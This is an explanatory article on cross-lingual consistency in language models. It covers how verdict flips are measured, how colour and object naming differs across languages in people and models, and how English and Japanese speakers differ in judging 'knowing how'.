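# Do language models apply the same concept or rule consistently across languages?

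## What does it mean for a model to apply a concept differently in another language?

Large language models are often used to decide whether a concept applies to a case. A moderation filter classifies posts as hateful or not, and a judge model grades answers against written criteria, called a rubric. Companies run the same model in many languages, and researchers have begun to check whether it classifies the same cases the same way in each.

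*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives an example of a model judging the same story differently in two languages. In the story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents' ultimatum when given the story in English but supported the parents when given a Chinese translation.

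### Concepts, rules and borderline cases

The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it applies to. A model applies a concept differently in another language when the extension differs by at least one case. In the example, the model applied "wrong" to the parents' ultimatum in English but did not apply the Chinese counterpart to it.

Some cases are borderline in any language, meaning that competent speakers may classify them either way. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of research on how people talk about language, uses a standard example from law, in which a rule bans vehicles from the park and someone has to decide whether it covers skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances. Two fluent English speakers can disagree about the skateboard. A model that classifies skateboards differently in English and Spanish is therefore less worrying than one that does so with lorries,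 which are clearly vehicles.

A rule attaches a consequence to a concept, as in "vehicles must stay out", and applying it takes more than knowing what the word means. An ambulance on call is a vehicle, but keeping it out may defeat the ban's purpose. In experiments reported in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), models' judgments of whether someone had broken a rule depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, as human judgments do. Translating a rule could change how a model understands either one. A specification is a written text, usually made of many such rules, that states how a model should behave or what it must allow or refuse.

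A multilingual model can be judged by two standards that can conflict. Cross-lingual consistency means giving the same verdict on the same case in every language. Folk-consistency means giving the verdict in each language that its ordinary speakers give. If most English speakers don't call a skateboard a "vehicle" but most speakers of another language apply their closest word to it, no model can meet both standards for skateboards.

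### What can vary

A language flip is a change in one model's verdict when only the language of the rule or the case changes. Many tests instead translate everything at once. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) gave five models the same English definitions of hateful, offensive and normal posts, and switched only the post between Urdu and an English translation. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) kept a dialogue fixed and switched the rubric between Korean and English.

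Li and colleagues varied both the language of the story and the language of the reasoning the model writes before its verdict, which gives four conditions for English and Chinese. Comparing English and Chinese reasoning about the same English story isolates the effect of the reasoning language. Changing the story's language while keeping the reasoning in English isolates the effect of the input language. In the paternity-test example, the verdict varied with the language of the reasoning. Li and colleagues make no claim about the model's internal computation.

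Sometimes a model answers differently in two languages because it recalled different facts, not because it reached a different verdict. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared the spread of answers that models gave to the same factual questions in different languages, on a scale where 0 means identical spreads. The average difference was 0.13 for questions about capitals and 0.41 for questions about people's occupations. A model that names one profession for a person in Bulgarian and another in Korean may still have one concept of a profession. It may have retrieved different information, or picked a different true answer for someone with two careers. Missing knowledge can also change a verdict. A moderation model that fails to recognise an Urdu slur will pass the post, even if it would treat a slur it recognised the same way in Urdu as in the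 other language.

Sometimes a model's judgment stays the same across languages and only its way of answering changes. A Japanese speaker who answers *hai* ("yes") to "Do you not agree?" means "I do not agree", because the *hai* confirms the negative. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models up to 105 moral stories in six languages and read each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening yes or no and once by the meaning of the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3% of replies to negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). A study that scored only the first word of replies to negative questions would report many changes of judgment that never happened.

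Tone is also separate from content. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of medical advice from how it is communicated. A doctor's chatbot could recommend the same treatment in two languages but word it quite differently for the patient.

### Measuring a flip

Suppose a model checks 100 cases against a rule, once in English and once in Spanish. It flags 30 cases as violations in each language, including 20 that it flags in both.

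| | Violation in Spanish | No violation in Spanish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation in English** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **No violation in English** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes. Here it is 10 + 10 out of 100, or 20%, so observed agreement is 0.80. Both totals are 30, so comparing only the totals would miss all 20 changes.

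An agreement of 0.80 sounds better than it is, because two sets of verdicts with no connection to each other would also agree fairly often. If the model handed out its 30 violations at random in each language, both verdicts would be "violation" in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of cases and "no violation" in 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the verdicts actually cover:

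kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. (Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two sets of verdicts.) Correcting for chance matters most when violations are rare, as they usually are in moderation. If the model found only 5 violations in each language and 2 were the same, the flip rate would be only 6%, but kappa would fall to about 0.37.

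Some of the 20% would have occurred without translation. Language models pick their words partly at random, and even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove the randomness, the same request can get a different verdict. The repeat baseline is how often that happens. Suppose the baseline here is 6%. This is realistic, since *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports 2–9% for leading judge models, and two reruns in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) changed roughly 3–7% of labels.

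Subtracting the 6% repeat baseline leaves 14 of the 20 points to explain. This slightly understates the real difference, because a chance slip in one language can make verdicts match when they would otherwise differ. If slips were independent and equally likely on every case, the model's settled verdicts would differ on about 16% of cases. With 30 violations per run, the 6% baseline corresponds to a kappa of about 0.86. The cross-language kappa of 0.52 should therefore be compared with 0.86 rather than 1, since noise alone keeps kappa below 1.

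The amount of variation between repeated runs differs widely from question to question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the most common verdict, but about three questions in ten produced no departures, and on one question 56% of runs departed. These rates can't be compared directly with a flip rate, which compares pairs of runs. If an item has two possible verdicts and a 14% departure rate, two single runs will differ about 24% of the time, so a repeat baseline has to compare pairs of runs too. Noise is concentrated on close calls, where one would also expect a change of language to alter the verdict.

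A study also needs to measure its baseline for run-to-run variation on the model it is testing, because models differ in how consistently they repeat their own answers. When *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) regraded Thai bar-exam essays at temperature 0, agreement between a model's own runs, on a measure related to kappa, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. A more reliable method is to reduce this variation by repeating each question and taking the most common answer. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) asked for each classification 30 times per language and used the majority. The models still rated the depression in social media posts as less severe in Chinese than in English.

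Even the 14 points cannot yet be attributed to language, because translating a text also rewords it. In *Historical Backtesting*, identical reruns of the judge agreed at a kappa of 0.90 or more, but when the instructions were reworded in the same language with the same meaning, agreement with the original was only 0.68 to 0.72. *Lost in Translation* (2026) controls for this by comparing rewordings within English, Hindi and Spanish as well as translations across them. Translation quality also matters. On a sample of 125 posts, Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that 12–15% of labels changed between the Urdu original and Google's English translation, compared with 19–25% for a weaker translation system. In their full study, 15.9% to 31.6% of labels changed, depending on the model, but the study did not repeat identical runs, so it is unknown how much of that change is noise.

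### Consistency and correctness

A low flip rate is not evidence that a model's verdicts are right. A model that answers "no" to everything has a flip rate of zero in every language but is useless as a judge. Kappa is undefined for such a model because chance agreement is already 1. Real models can come close to this. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) put 48 Swiss referendums to several models. In German, Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of them, at about the same rate for progressive and conservative proposals. A model that voted yes on 3 of the 48 in each of two languages would give the same answer in both languages on 42 of them (88%), even if its yes votes never coincided.

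Repeatability can mislead in the same way, because a model can reliably repeat the same mistake. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), two of the judge models tested scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdict when rerun, yet strongly favoured answers because of their position in the prompt.

A perfectly accurate model is consistent wherever the right answer is the same in every language, but it would have to change its answer where the right answer differs. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), which trains models to agree across languages, warns that enforcing agreement too strictly could erase legitimate variation of this kind.

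Unless a model is perfectly accurate in both languages, its accuracy does not determine how often its answers change between them. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases in each language. If it gets the same ten cases wrong in both, none of its answers change, but if the errors fall on entirely different cases, 20 do. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four judge models on the ordinary, non-adversarial part of a benchmark. They picked the better of two answers 92.7% of the time in English and 87.9% in Chinese. That gap requires only about 5% of verdicts to change, but 12.9% did. Some of the excess is presumably noise, which Yin did not measure by repeating identical inputs, but good average accuracy clearly did not guarantee stable verdicts.

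Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, separate gains in consistency from gains in accuracy. They take pairs of answers to the same factual question in two languages and group them by whether both, one or neither is right. They measure how often the answers in each group agree under an ordinary method of asking, then weight those rates by the share of pairs in each group under a new method. This gives the consistency expected if the new method had improved only accuracy, and they count any agreement beyond it as a gain in consistency itself. Consistency was 6 points higher than expected when the model worked through a question in many languages and took the majority answer, and 4.3 points higher when it chose one language to think in.

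The test suits questions with many possible answers, where two wrong answers can differ. On yes-or-no questions with one right answer, two wrong answers always match, so knowing whether a model was right or wrong in each language already tells us whether its answers agree. For these questions, one has to compare models of equal accuracy and check whether each model's errors fall on the same cases in both languages.

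### Two readings of a flip

If a flip survives the repeats, the rewordings and a second translator, it may reflect a real difference in meaning. In that case the translated word has a different extension from the original, and the model has learned both words correctly. *Language Unalignability* (2026) offers a theoretical basis for this reading. It identifies a concept with the cloud of contexts in which people use a word. For honorifics or historically loaded terms, the clouds of a word and its translation may not have matching structures, and then there is no single extension for the model to preserve. A flip of this kind would be an example of folk-consistency.

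The alternative explanation is a fault in training. Models learn from far more text in some languages than in others. In a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, a model may miss an idiom or misread a negation, and its answer then doesn't match how any speakers use the concept. Xu and Hu chose English and Chinese partly to weaken this explanation, since both languages have plenty of text. Their choice doesn't rule it out, because having plenty of text in both languages doesn't make the training text equal. Xu and Hu themselves point to a different explanation, which is that the training data associate different social attitudes with each language.

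Medical researchers are similarly divided. According to Bui and colleagues, most builders of multilingual medical tests translate one answer key and count every departure from it as an error, while others hold that a correct answer can differ between settings. Bui and colleagues also warn against treating language as a stand-in for culture. A question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, and a difference in local practice among the three is not a difference in what the Spanish words mean. Differences in meaning and faults in training both produce flips, so the flip rate alone cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers need human speakers of each language to judge the same cases.

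## Do models follow each language's own words when they name colours and objects?

Researchers have gathered more judgments of that kind about colours than about any other subject. For more than fifty years, they have shown speakers of different languages the same colour samples and asked them to name each one. Researchers can therefore compare a model's Russian colour names with those of Russian speakers, as well as with the model's own English names.

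### How languages divide colours

The samples are Munsell chips, standardised squares of colour graded by hue, lightness and intensity. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared speakers of 20 languages in 1969, and the World Color Survey later showed 330 chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages. *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception using Multilingual Online Recruitment* (Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) summarises the findings. Every language had a small set of common colour words, but their number and boundaries varied greatly. Languages with similar numbers of words tended to draw similar boundaries.

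Blue is the best-known case. Russian has no single everyday word for it. Speakers call dark blues *siniy* and light blues *goluboy*, and they treat the two as separate colours rather than treating one as a kind of the other, as English does with navy and blue. Greek has a similar pair, *ble* and *galazio*. According to *Colour in Translation* (Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the word *burou* in Himba, a language of Namibia, covers colours that American English speakers divide among nine names, from "navy blue" to "turquoise".

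The World Color Survey left out large written languages such as English and Spanish, partly because researchers suspected that global contact had made their colour words alike. Niedermann and colleagues tested this on 2,280 people in 22 languages. Each participant had grown up speaking only one language and named 50 of the 330 chips online, using one everyday, non-compound word for each. The researchers mapped each language's colours by taking the most common answer for each chip, and the maps still differed. Italian speakers distinguished *blu*, *azzurro* and *celeste*, while Vietnamese speakers used *xanh*, which covers both green and blue, for 148 of the 330 chips.

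To measure how far two maps differ, Niedermann and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index, which works even when the maps have no words in common. One takes every pair of chips and notes whether each map puts the two under a single name. Suppose an English map calls four of six chips blue and two green. A Russian map splits the four blues into two *siniy* and two *goluboy*, and keeps the two greens together. Of the 15 possible pairs, the English map puts 7 under one name (6 among the blues and 1 among the greens) and the Russian map puts 3. All 3 of those are together in English too. Unrelated maps with the same group sizes would share 7 × 3 / 15 = 1.4 pairs on average, and the average of 7 and 3 is 5, so:

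index = (shared − chance) / (average − chance) = (3 − 1.4) / (5 − 1.4) ≈ 0.44

The index is interpreted on the same scale as kappa. The calculation doesn't use the names themselves, so a map that swapped "red" and "green" throughout would still score 1 against the original.

On this measure the English map scored 0.70 against the Dutch one, 0.59 against the Italian, 0.55 against the Russian and 0.42 against the Japanese. For comparison, when Niedermann and colleagues split each language's participants into two halves, the halves usually agreed at about 0.69. So Dutch and English speakers name colours about as similarly as two groups of speakers of one language, while the Italian and Russian maps differ from the English one by more than sampling noise would explain. The Japanese figure is harder to interpret because the two Japanese halves agreed with each other at only 0.43. This low agreement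 is probably due in part to spelling, since the Japanese map lists a phonetic spelling of "green" and a version in Chinese characters as different colours.

### Bottles, birds and wool

Languages also divide everyday objects differently. In 1999 Malt and colleagues showed 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. The three groups largely agreed on which containers resembled each other but divided them differently when naming them. The most common Chinese word, for example, covered most of the containers that English speakers separated into bottles and jars.

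Bilingual people do not always name objects the way monolingual speakers of each language do. Ameel and colleagues (2005) compared Belgians who spoke only Dutch or only French with Belgians who had grown up with both. The bilinguals' ways of naming containers and dishes were more similar across the two languages than those of the two monolingual groups. A multilingual model is more like a bilingual speaker than a monolingual one, so some convergence between its languages would not by itself be a sign of poor training.

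Such differences are common beyond colours and crockery. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) traced 83 concepts through translations of the Bible. The method starts from an English word and finds the strings of letters that appear in the same verses in the other language. It then searches back from those strings to English. If the search returns only the original word, the two languages match one to one for that concept. Starting from "hair", the search through Yoruba returns both "hair" and "wool", because *irun* means both. Swahili *tumbo* likewise means both "belly" and "womb".

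A linguist checked the results for "bird" by hand in 1,331 languages. The match was one to one in 687 of them, and in 579 the strings also covered a related meaning such as "dove" or "fly". Some of these overlaps come from how words are built. For example, the Mandarin word for ostrich contains the word for bird, but this doesn't suggest that Mandarin speakers have a different idea of birds.

Liu and colleagues also found that concrete concepts match one to one more often than abstract ones. If that holds generally, a rule about birds should translate more reliably than a rule about faith. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, found a pattern that fits this less well. They compared how two older language models relate 196 basic concepts to one another within each of 81 languages. Words for actions, tools, numbers and colours showed more similar relations across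 languages than words for nature and movement, but the agreement was weak throughout. In one of the models, the average correlation was about 0.13 for the first group and 0.08 for the second, which may reflect the models more than the languages.

### GPT-4 and the two Russian blues

In an early test, *Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* (2018) used the 330 survey chips to compare small models trained to describe colours in English, Chinese or both. The bilingual model kept the main contrasts of each language rather than averaging them. Outside those contrasts, the two languages had some influence on each other. "Teal" was a common answer from the English-only model but not from the bilingual one, and the bilingual model had a common Chinese word for orange that the Chinese-only model lacked. This is a milder form of what Ameel and colleagues saw in people.

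In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave the naming task to three general-purpose OpenAI models in English and Russian. Each prompt gave a chip's colour only as a hex code, the six-character code web pages use to specify a colour, and asked which of 15 names fitted it best. GPT-4 had supplied the names when asked to list 15 basic colours. Marjieh and colleagues repeated the question ten times per chip, shuffling the names each time, and had 103 British and 51 Russian participants choose from the same kind of list on screen.

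The adjusted Rand index between each model's map and the human map in the same language rose from one model to the next:

| Model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The British participants' map agreed with those from an earlier laboratory study of English speakers at 0.73 to 0.75, well above GPT-4's 0.59. Niedermann and colleagues also found an agreement of 0.59 between English and Italian speakers, so GPT-4's colour naming in English was about as far from English usage as Italian is. This comparison is only rough, because their participants named colours freely instead of choosing from a list.

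GPT-4 distinguished the two Russian blues. *Siniy* (dark blue) was its most common answer for 18 chips and *goluboy* (light blue) for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for the Russian participants. It also distinguished violet from lilac, in roughly the same proportions as the participants. GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, made a similar distinction between the blues, so a model doesn't need to see colours to learn it.

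Marjieh and colleagues do not settle why this happens. The language of the prompt may change how the model represents the colour itself, or the model may represent the colour in the same way and attach different names to it. There is some evidence of the first effect in people. In a 2007 experiment, Russian speakers were quicker to tell two blues apart when one was *siniy* and the other *goluboy*, while English speakers showed no such advantage. Under either explanation, the range of colours a word covers differs between languages, which is enough to change a classification.

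The test's use of hex codes and a fixed list of 15 names limits how far its results generalise. GPT-4's naming got worse when Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hex codes with coordinates from two other standard colour systems. They suggest that the model learned its colour names largely from web pages, where hex codes are common. The list also kept the models from using rare words, and rare words mattered a good deal when another study let GPT-4 answer freely.

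### Free naming in 22 languages

Niedermann and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions as their human participants, professionally translated into each of the 22 languages, and again used hex codes. They sampled 50 answers for every chip, or 16,500 per language, which removes most of the run-to-run noise from the maps. GPT-4 divided up the colours differently in different languages. In Vietnamese it used *xanh*, which covers both green and blue, for 140 chips, close to the speakers' 148, but in English it separated the two colours.

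It generally used too many words, however. The published maps for five languages give these counts:

| Language | Colour names on the speakers' map | Colour names on GPT-4's map |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 21 |
| German | 13 | 18 |
| Korean | 16 | 24 |
| Arabic | 18 | 21 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 11 |

The counts are slightly inflated on both sides. For example, GPT-4's Arabic map lists the masculine and feminine forms of "blue" separately. But the excess is too large and too regular to come from spelling differences. In English, GPT-4 used names such as "bronze", "mint" and "burgundy", although it was told to give the name one would use in everyday life. In the German maps, such specific names displaced common ones. German speakers called 87 chips *grün* (green) and 71 *blau* (blue), while GPT-4 used those words for only 38 and 42 chips. Its most common name was *türkis* (turquoise), which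 it used for 55.

Niedermann and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index only to compare human maps with each other. They report that people and GPT-4 shared 59% of colour names on average. The number of names GPT-4 used in a language had a correlation of only 0.39 with the number its speakers used. A version of GPT-4 that was shown coloured squares instead of codes also used more names than people did. Niedermann and colleagues suspect that training mainly on written text teaches a model little about which words people use in conversation.

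So GPT-4 followed some of the large divisions in each language but divided them more finely than speakers do. Whether the extra names matter depends on the task. Someone who calls a label "navy" will normally still agree that it is blue. In a naming test, the model chooses the best word, whereas applying a rule requires it to decide whether a given word applies, and none of these studies tested that.

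### Too few words in small models

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They showed 957 coloured squares to six models that take images as input, and each model named each square 100 times. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The researchers then repeated the test in nine other languages and counted the colour terms that all the models used in each.

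Chinese had 22 such terms and English 21. Spanish had 13, German 9, Russian 8, Italian and Portuguese 7 each, and French, Japanese and Korean 6 each. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, noting that even closely related languages such as Spanish and Italian had quite different totals. Human usage partly supports this explanation. The Italian speakers in the 22-language study used 14 colour names, more than the 10 on one of the English maps, so a shortage of Italian colour words cannot explain the low Italian count.

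But the count is a poor measure of what any one model knows. A term counts only if it appears in every model's answers, so a single model with weak Italian can remove a word from the list. The Italian list has no *rosso* (red), and neither the Italian nor the French list has the plain word for green, even though green was the models' most frequent colour in both languages. Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge that the totals depend on which models they include. Their results are good evidence that the models' ability varies by language, but not that a typical model has only six colour words in French. Without human participants in each language, the results also can't show whether a model puts the boundary of *bleu* where French speakers do.

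### From the word back to the colour

Mylonas and colleagues reversed the task and asked a model for the colour that best fits a word. They collected about 70,000 free colour names from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, and worked out which names each group needs to cover the whole range of colours. American English needed 47, British English 32, Greek 32, French 27 and Himba 7. The two English counts differ by more than the Greek and French counts do, so "English usage" is a simplification. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 make 552 translations of these names and give the screen colour that best represents each one.

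Claude mostly gave the same screen colour whatever the language. For "blue", French *bleu* and Greek *ble*, it gave pure screen blue, with no red or green component. Speakers' own best examples differ between languages. Mylonas and colleagues conclude that Claude maps every language's words onto one universal set of colours, which seems to contradict the findings on GPT-4.

There are reasons to doubt that Claude's colour examples show it ignoring differences between languages. Mylonas and colleagues measured the distance between Claude's examples and the speakers' on a scale where 1 is barely visible and anything over 10 is very large. Claude missed by an average of 16.9 in both French and American English, and an error of that size in English can't come from ignoring differences between languages. It may come from the way people write colours in code, where "blue" by convention means pure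 screen blue, a more intense colour than most speakers would choose. Claude also gave its examples in the same chat in which it had just translated the words, which could have made its answers more alike across languages. And two words can share a best example while covering different ranges of colour. Claude was clearly worse only in Himba, with an average miss of 28.1. It may simply not know the Himba colour words, since it consistently failed to translate them when given them directly.

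Measurements from inside models fit the idea that a shared colour scheme and language-specific naming can coexist. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave six small models colour descriptions in up to ten languages and recorded which colours the models represented as similar at each layer. These patterns of similarity were most alike across languages in the early layers and grew less alike towards the output. One would expect this if the models chose language-specific names late in processing, but Loyola and colleagues did not test naming.

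### Newer models

The GPT-4 version in the 22-language study dates from June 2023, and nobody appears to have published an equally broad comparison on a recent frontier model. The closest newer replication covers only English. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B name the 330 chips using terms that English speakers had produced. Gemini's map scored 0.69 for agreement with the human map when shown the colours and 0.65 when given their codes, while Llama's scored 0.55 with a simpler naming scheme. Imel and Zaslavsky used a different measure of alignment from Marjieh and colleagues, so these scores don't show whether models have improved since GPT-4.

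A second experiment in the same paper helps show whether models merely repeat the colour words in their training text. Imel and Zaslavsky invented words, assigned them to colours at random and showed a model a small sample of the pairs. The model then named all 330 chips with the invented words, and a sample of its answers became the lesson for the next round. Over many rounds, the random vocabularies came to resemble those in the World Color Survey, as they had when people did the same task. The models evidently have some general tendency towards human-like colour categories. This tendency could help them name colours in a language with little training text, but the resulting categories might be plausible without matching those its speakers use.

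### A rule about blue labels

The Russian figures give an idea of what a naming difference can do to a rule. Suppose a warehouse has the rule "Refrigerate parcels with blue labels", and a translator renders "blue" as *siniy*. Assume for simplicity that label colours are spread like the Munsell chips, and that English "blue" covers exactly the colours that Russians call *siniy* or *goluboy*. The counts from Marjieh and colleagues then give:

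| Whose naming | *Siniy* | *Goluboy* | Blue labels covered by the Russian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speakers | 29 | 26 | 29 of 55 (53%) |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 33 | 18 of 51 (35%) |

A model that used *siniy* exactly as Russians do would change its answer on 26 of the 55 colours when the rule was translated from English to Russian. Nearly half the parcels that should be refrigerated would stay on the shelf, even though the model followed each language's usage perfectly. The translation causes this error, and writing "*siniy* or *goluboy*" would fix it without changing the model.

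GPT-4 would add errors of its own. Its main answer was *siniy* for 18 chips, compared with 29 for the Russian participants, so at least 11 chips that Russians call *siniy* get another name from GPT-4. Rewriting the rule to include both *siniy* and *goluboy* would cover any of these that GPT-4 calls *goluboy*, but not any that it calls violet or turquoise.

The rule would become broader in Vietnamese if it were translated with the bare word *xanh*, because green-labelled parcels would then go in the refrigerator too. A careful translator would avoid this by adding a word to specify which *xanh* is meant, just as English speakers can say "light blue". The experiment allowed only single words, so the maps exaggerate how much a well-written rule would have to lose in translation.

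Naming an object's colour also differs from naming the colour of a plain square. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that the colour name depends on the object. One of their models added words such as "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers for sofas but 6% for cubes, although both appeared in the same range of colours. They made this comparison only in English, so it remains unknown whether the effect differs between languages.

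### Containers remain untested

Nobody appears to have repeated the container study on language models. It would be fairly easy to show a model photographs of the 60 objects, ask for their names in English, Spanish and Chinese, and compare the resulting groups with those of each language's speakers. Containers would be a harder test than colours in one respect, because many web pages list colour names beside hex codes, but there is no similar code a model could use to decide whether a squat plastic tub with a screw top is a jar.

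A model might group the objects as each language's speakers do, or it might use the English groups in every language and translate the labels. Its groups might also fall between those of the two languages, as the Belgian bilinguals' did. Comparing the model's groups in two languages with those of monolingual speakers would show which of these it does.

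## Does a model judge "knowing how" differently in English and Japanese?

Japanese has a phrase that matches the English "know how to" almost word for word, and professional translators accept the match. But when English and Japanese speakers read the same story about a man who has studied skiing but never tried it, most English speakers say that he doesn't know how to ski, and most Japanese speakers say that he does. This difference is harder for a translator to see than the one between English "blue" and the two Russian words for it.

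A mismatch like this is easy to miss in a rule. Suppose a ski-hire shop tells its booking chatbot to lend skis only to customers who know how to ski. The Japanese version would look like a faithful translation, but in ordinary Japanese usage it would cover many beginners whom the English version excludes.

### A book about skiing and an operation for singing

The evidence comes mainly from two stories. In the first, a student called Tom, who has never skied, reads a beginner's book from cover to cover and watches skiing videos repeatedly before a trip with friends. In the second, a schoolboy called Ken sings out of tune, so his father hires a surgeon to turn him into a good singer while he sleeps. Ken knows nothing about the operation. The next time he goes to karaoke, he sings perfectly, and he now thinks of himself as a good singer.

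Mizumoto (2024), in *Knowledge-how, Ability, and Linguistic Variance*, gave each story to about 100 English speakers and about 100 Japanese speakers. Each survey contained one story and a yes-or-no question, either whether Tom knows how to ski or whether Ken knows how to sing well.

| Story | Has learned the method | Can do it | English speakers answering yes | Japanese speakers answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
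| Tom (skiing) | Yes | No | 19% | 68% |
| Ken (karaoke) | No | Yes | 79% | 17% |

The margins of error are about ten points at most, far smaller than the gaps. English speakers judge mostly by whether the person can do the thing, and Japanese speakers by whether he has learned how it is done. Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto had already suggested a grammatical reason in *Knowing How in Japanese*. On their analysis, the Japanese phrase is about how one ought to do something and has no direct link to ability, so it fits Tom, who has learned what a skier ought to do, better than Ken, who has learned nothing.

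Speakers of the same language don't all agree. Two English speakers picked at random would give different answers about Tom 31% of the time, and two Japanese speakers would do so 44% of the time. An English speaker and a Japanese speaker would differ 61% of the time. For Ken, the corresponding figures are 33%, 28% and 69%. Tom is therefore fairly close to a borderline case in Japanese, and a model that always answered yes about Tom in Japanese would still contradict about a third of Japanese speakers.

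### Do the words cause the difference?

In Ken's story, the Japanese participants said no far more often than the English speakers did, so a general readiness to say yes can't explain their answers about Tom. Mizumoto also reports that in separate, unpublished work, most Japanese speakers did not think someone who had only learned from a book could ski. Japanese speakers therefore seem to agree with English speakers that Tom can't ski, and to disagree only about whether he knows how.

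In an earlier survey, the same group of philosophers asked people to mark sentences that sounded unnatural. About 63% of English speakers marked "I know how to swim, though I can't swim", said by someone who had only read a book about swimming. Among Japanese speakers, the figure was 16% for one way of saying "know how" and 3% for another. About 80% of every group marked a sentence about knowing how to spell "silhouette" but being unable to spell it correctly. So the Japanese participants differed on physical skills, where a person can learn the method without gaining the ability, and were not just more tolerant of odd sentences.

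However, English "know how" doesn't simply mean "can". In an earlier version of Ken's story, people were asked whether he knew how to sing well just after the operation, before he had sung. Only 40% of English speakers said that he did, compared with 70% when the question came after his performance. His ability was the same at both points, so English speakers apparently also care whether the person is aware of the ability. A translator could change the ski shop's rule to "customers who can ski", which would probably exclude Tom in Japanese, but the new rule would not cover exactly the same people as the English one.

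The studies compared different people as well as different languages. The English speakers came from an American crowdwork site and the Japanese speakers from a Japanese one, and the Japanese groups were on average six and ten years older. Mizumoto accepts that cultural differences could play some part, but he argues that meaning is the better explanation. A cultural explanation would have to account for both gaps, which run in opposite directions, and he knows of no cultural difference that predicts either. That seems right, though a study that randomly assigned bilingual people to one language or the other would give stronger evidence.

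*Is KNOW a semantic universal?* (Farese, 2018) discusses the view of one school of linguists that every language has a word for the concept English expresses with "know". Mizumoto had offered Japanese as a counterexample because he thinks neither of its two everyday verbs for knowing is an exact equivalent. But the choice of verb makes almost no difference to how Japanese speakers judge the stories above. With the second verb, 67% said that Tom knows how to ski and 16% that Ken knows how to sing well. The gap in "know how" would therefore remain even if one of the verbs matched "know" exactly.

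Having two words also doesn't prove that a language has two concepts. German uses *wissen* for knowing a fact and *kennen* for knowing a person or thing, but *Knowledge in English and German* argues that both words share a single basic meaning. A rule depends on which cases its words cover, and the number of words in a language doesn't reveal that.

### Luck and knowledge in 17 languages

Researchers who have compared how people in different countries judge knowledge have mostly reported agreement. They usually test judgments about knowing that something is so. In one story, Paul's wife Mary is late home, so he phones a hospital, which confirms it has admitted a Mary Jones. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife happens to be in another hospital after a heart attack. Paul has a good reason to believe that his wife is in hospital, and his belief is true, but only by luck. Philosophers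 call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who used such cases in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, gave this story and a similar one to speakers of English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. One question offered a choice between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know". In every group a majority, from 65% to 95%, chose the second answer. These figures cover only 245 of the 521 participants, because the analysis excluded anyone who thought one of the beliefs in the survey was unjustified.

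A larger study by Machery, Stich, Mizumoto and colleagues, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, points the same way. It tested the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages, and at 23 of the sites most people said that Paul only thought he knew. The exception was a sample of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. *Registered Replication Report*, with 4,724 participants in 19 regions, also found that people attribute knowledge less often when a belief is true by luck.

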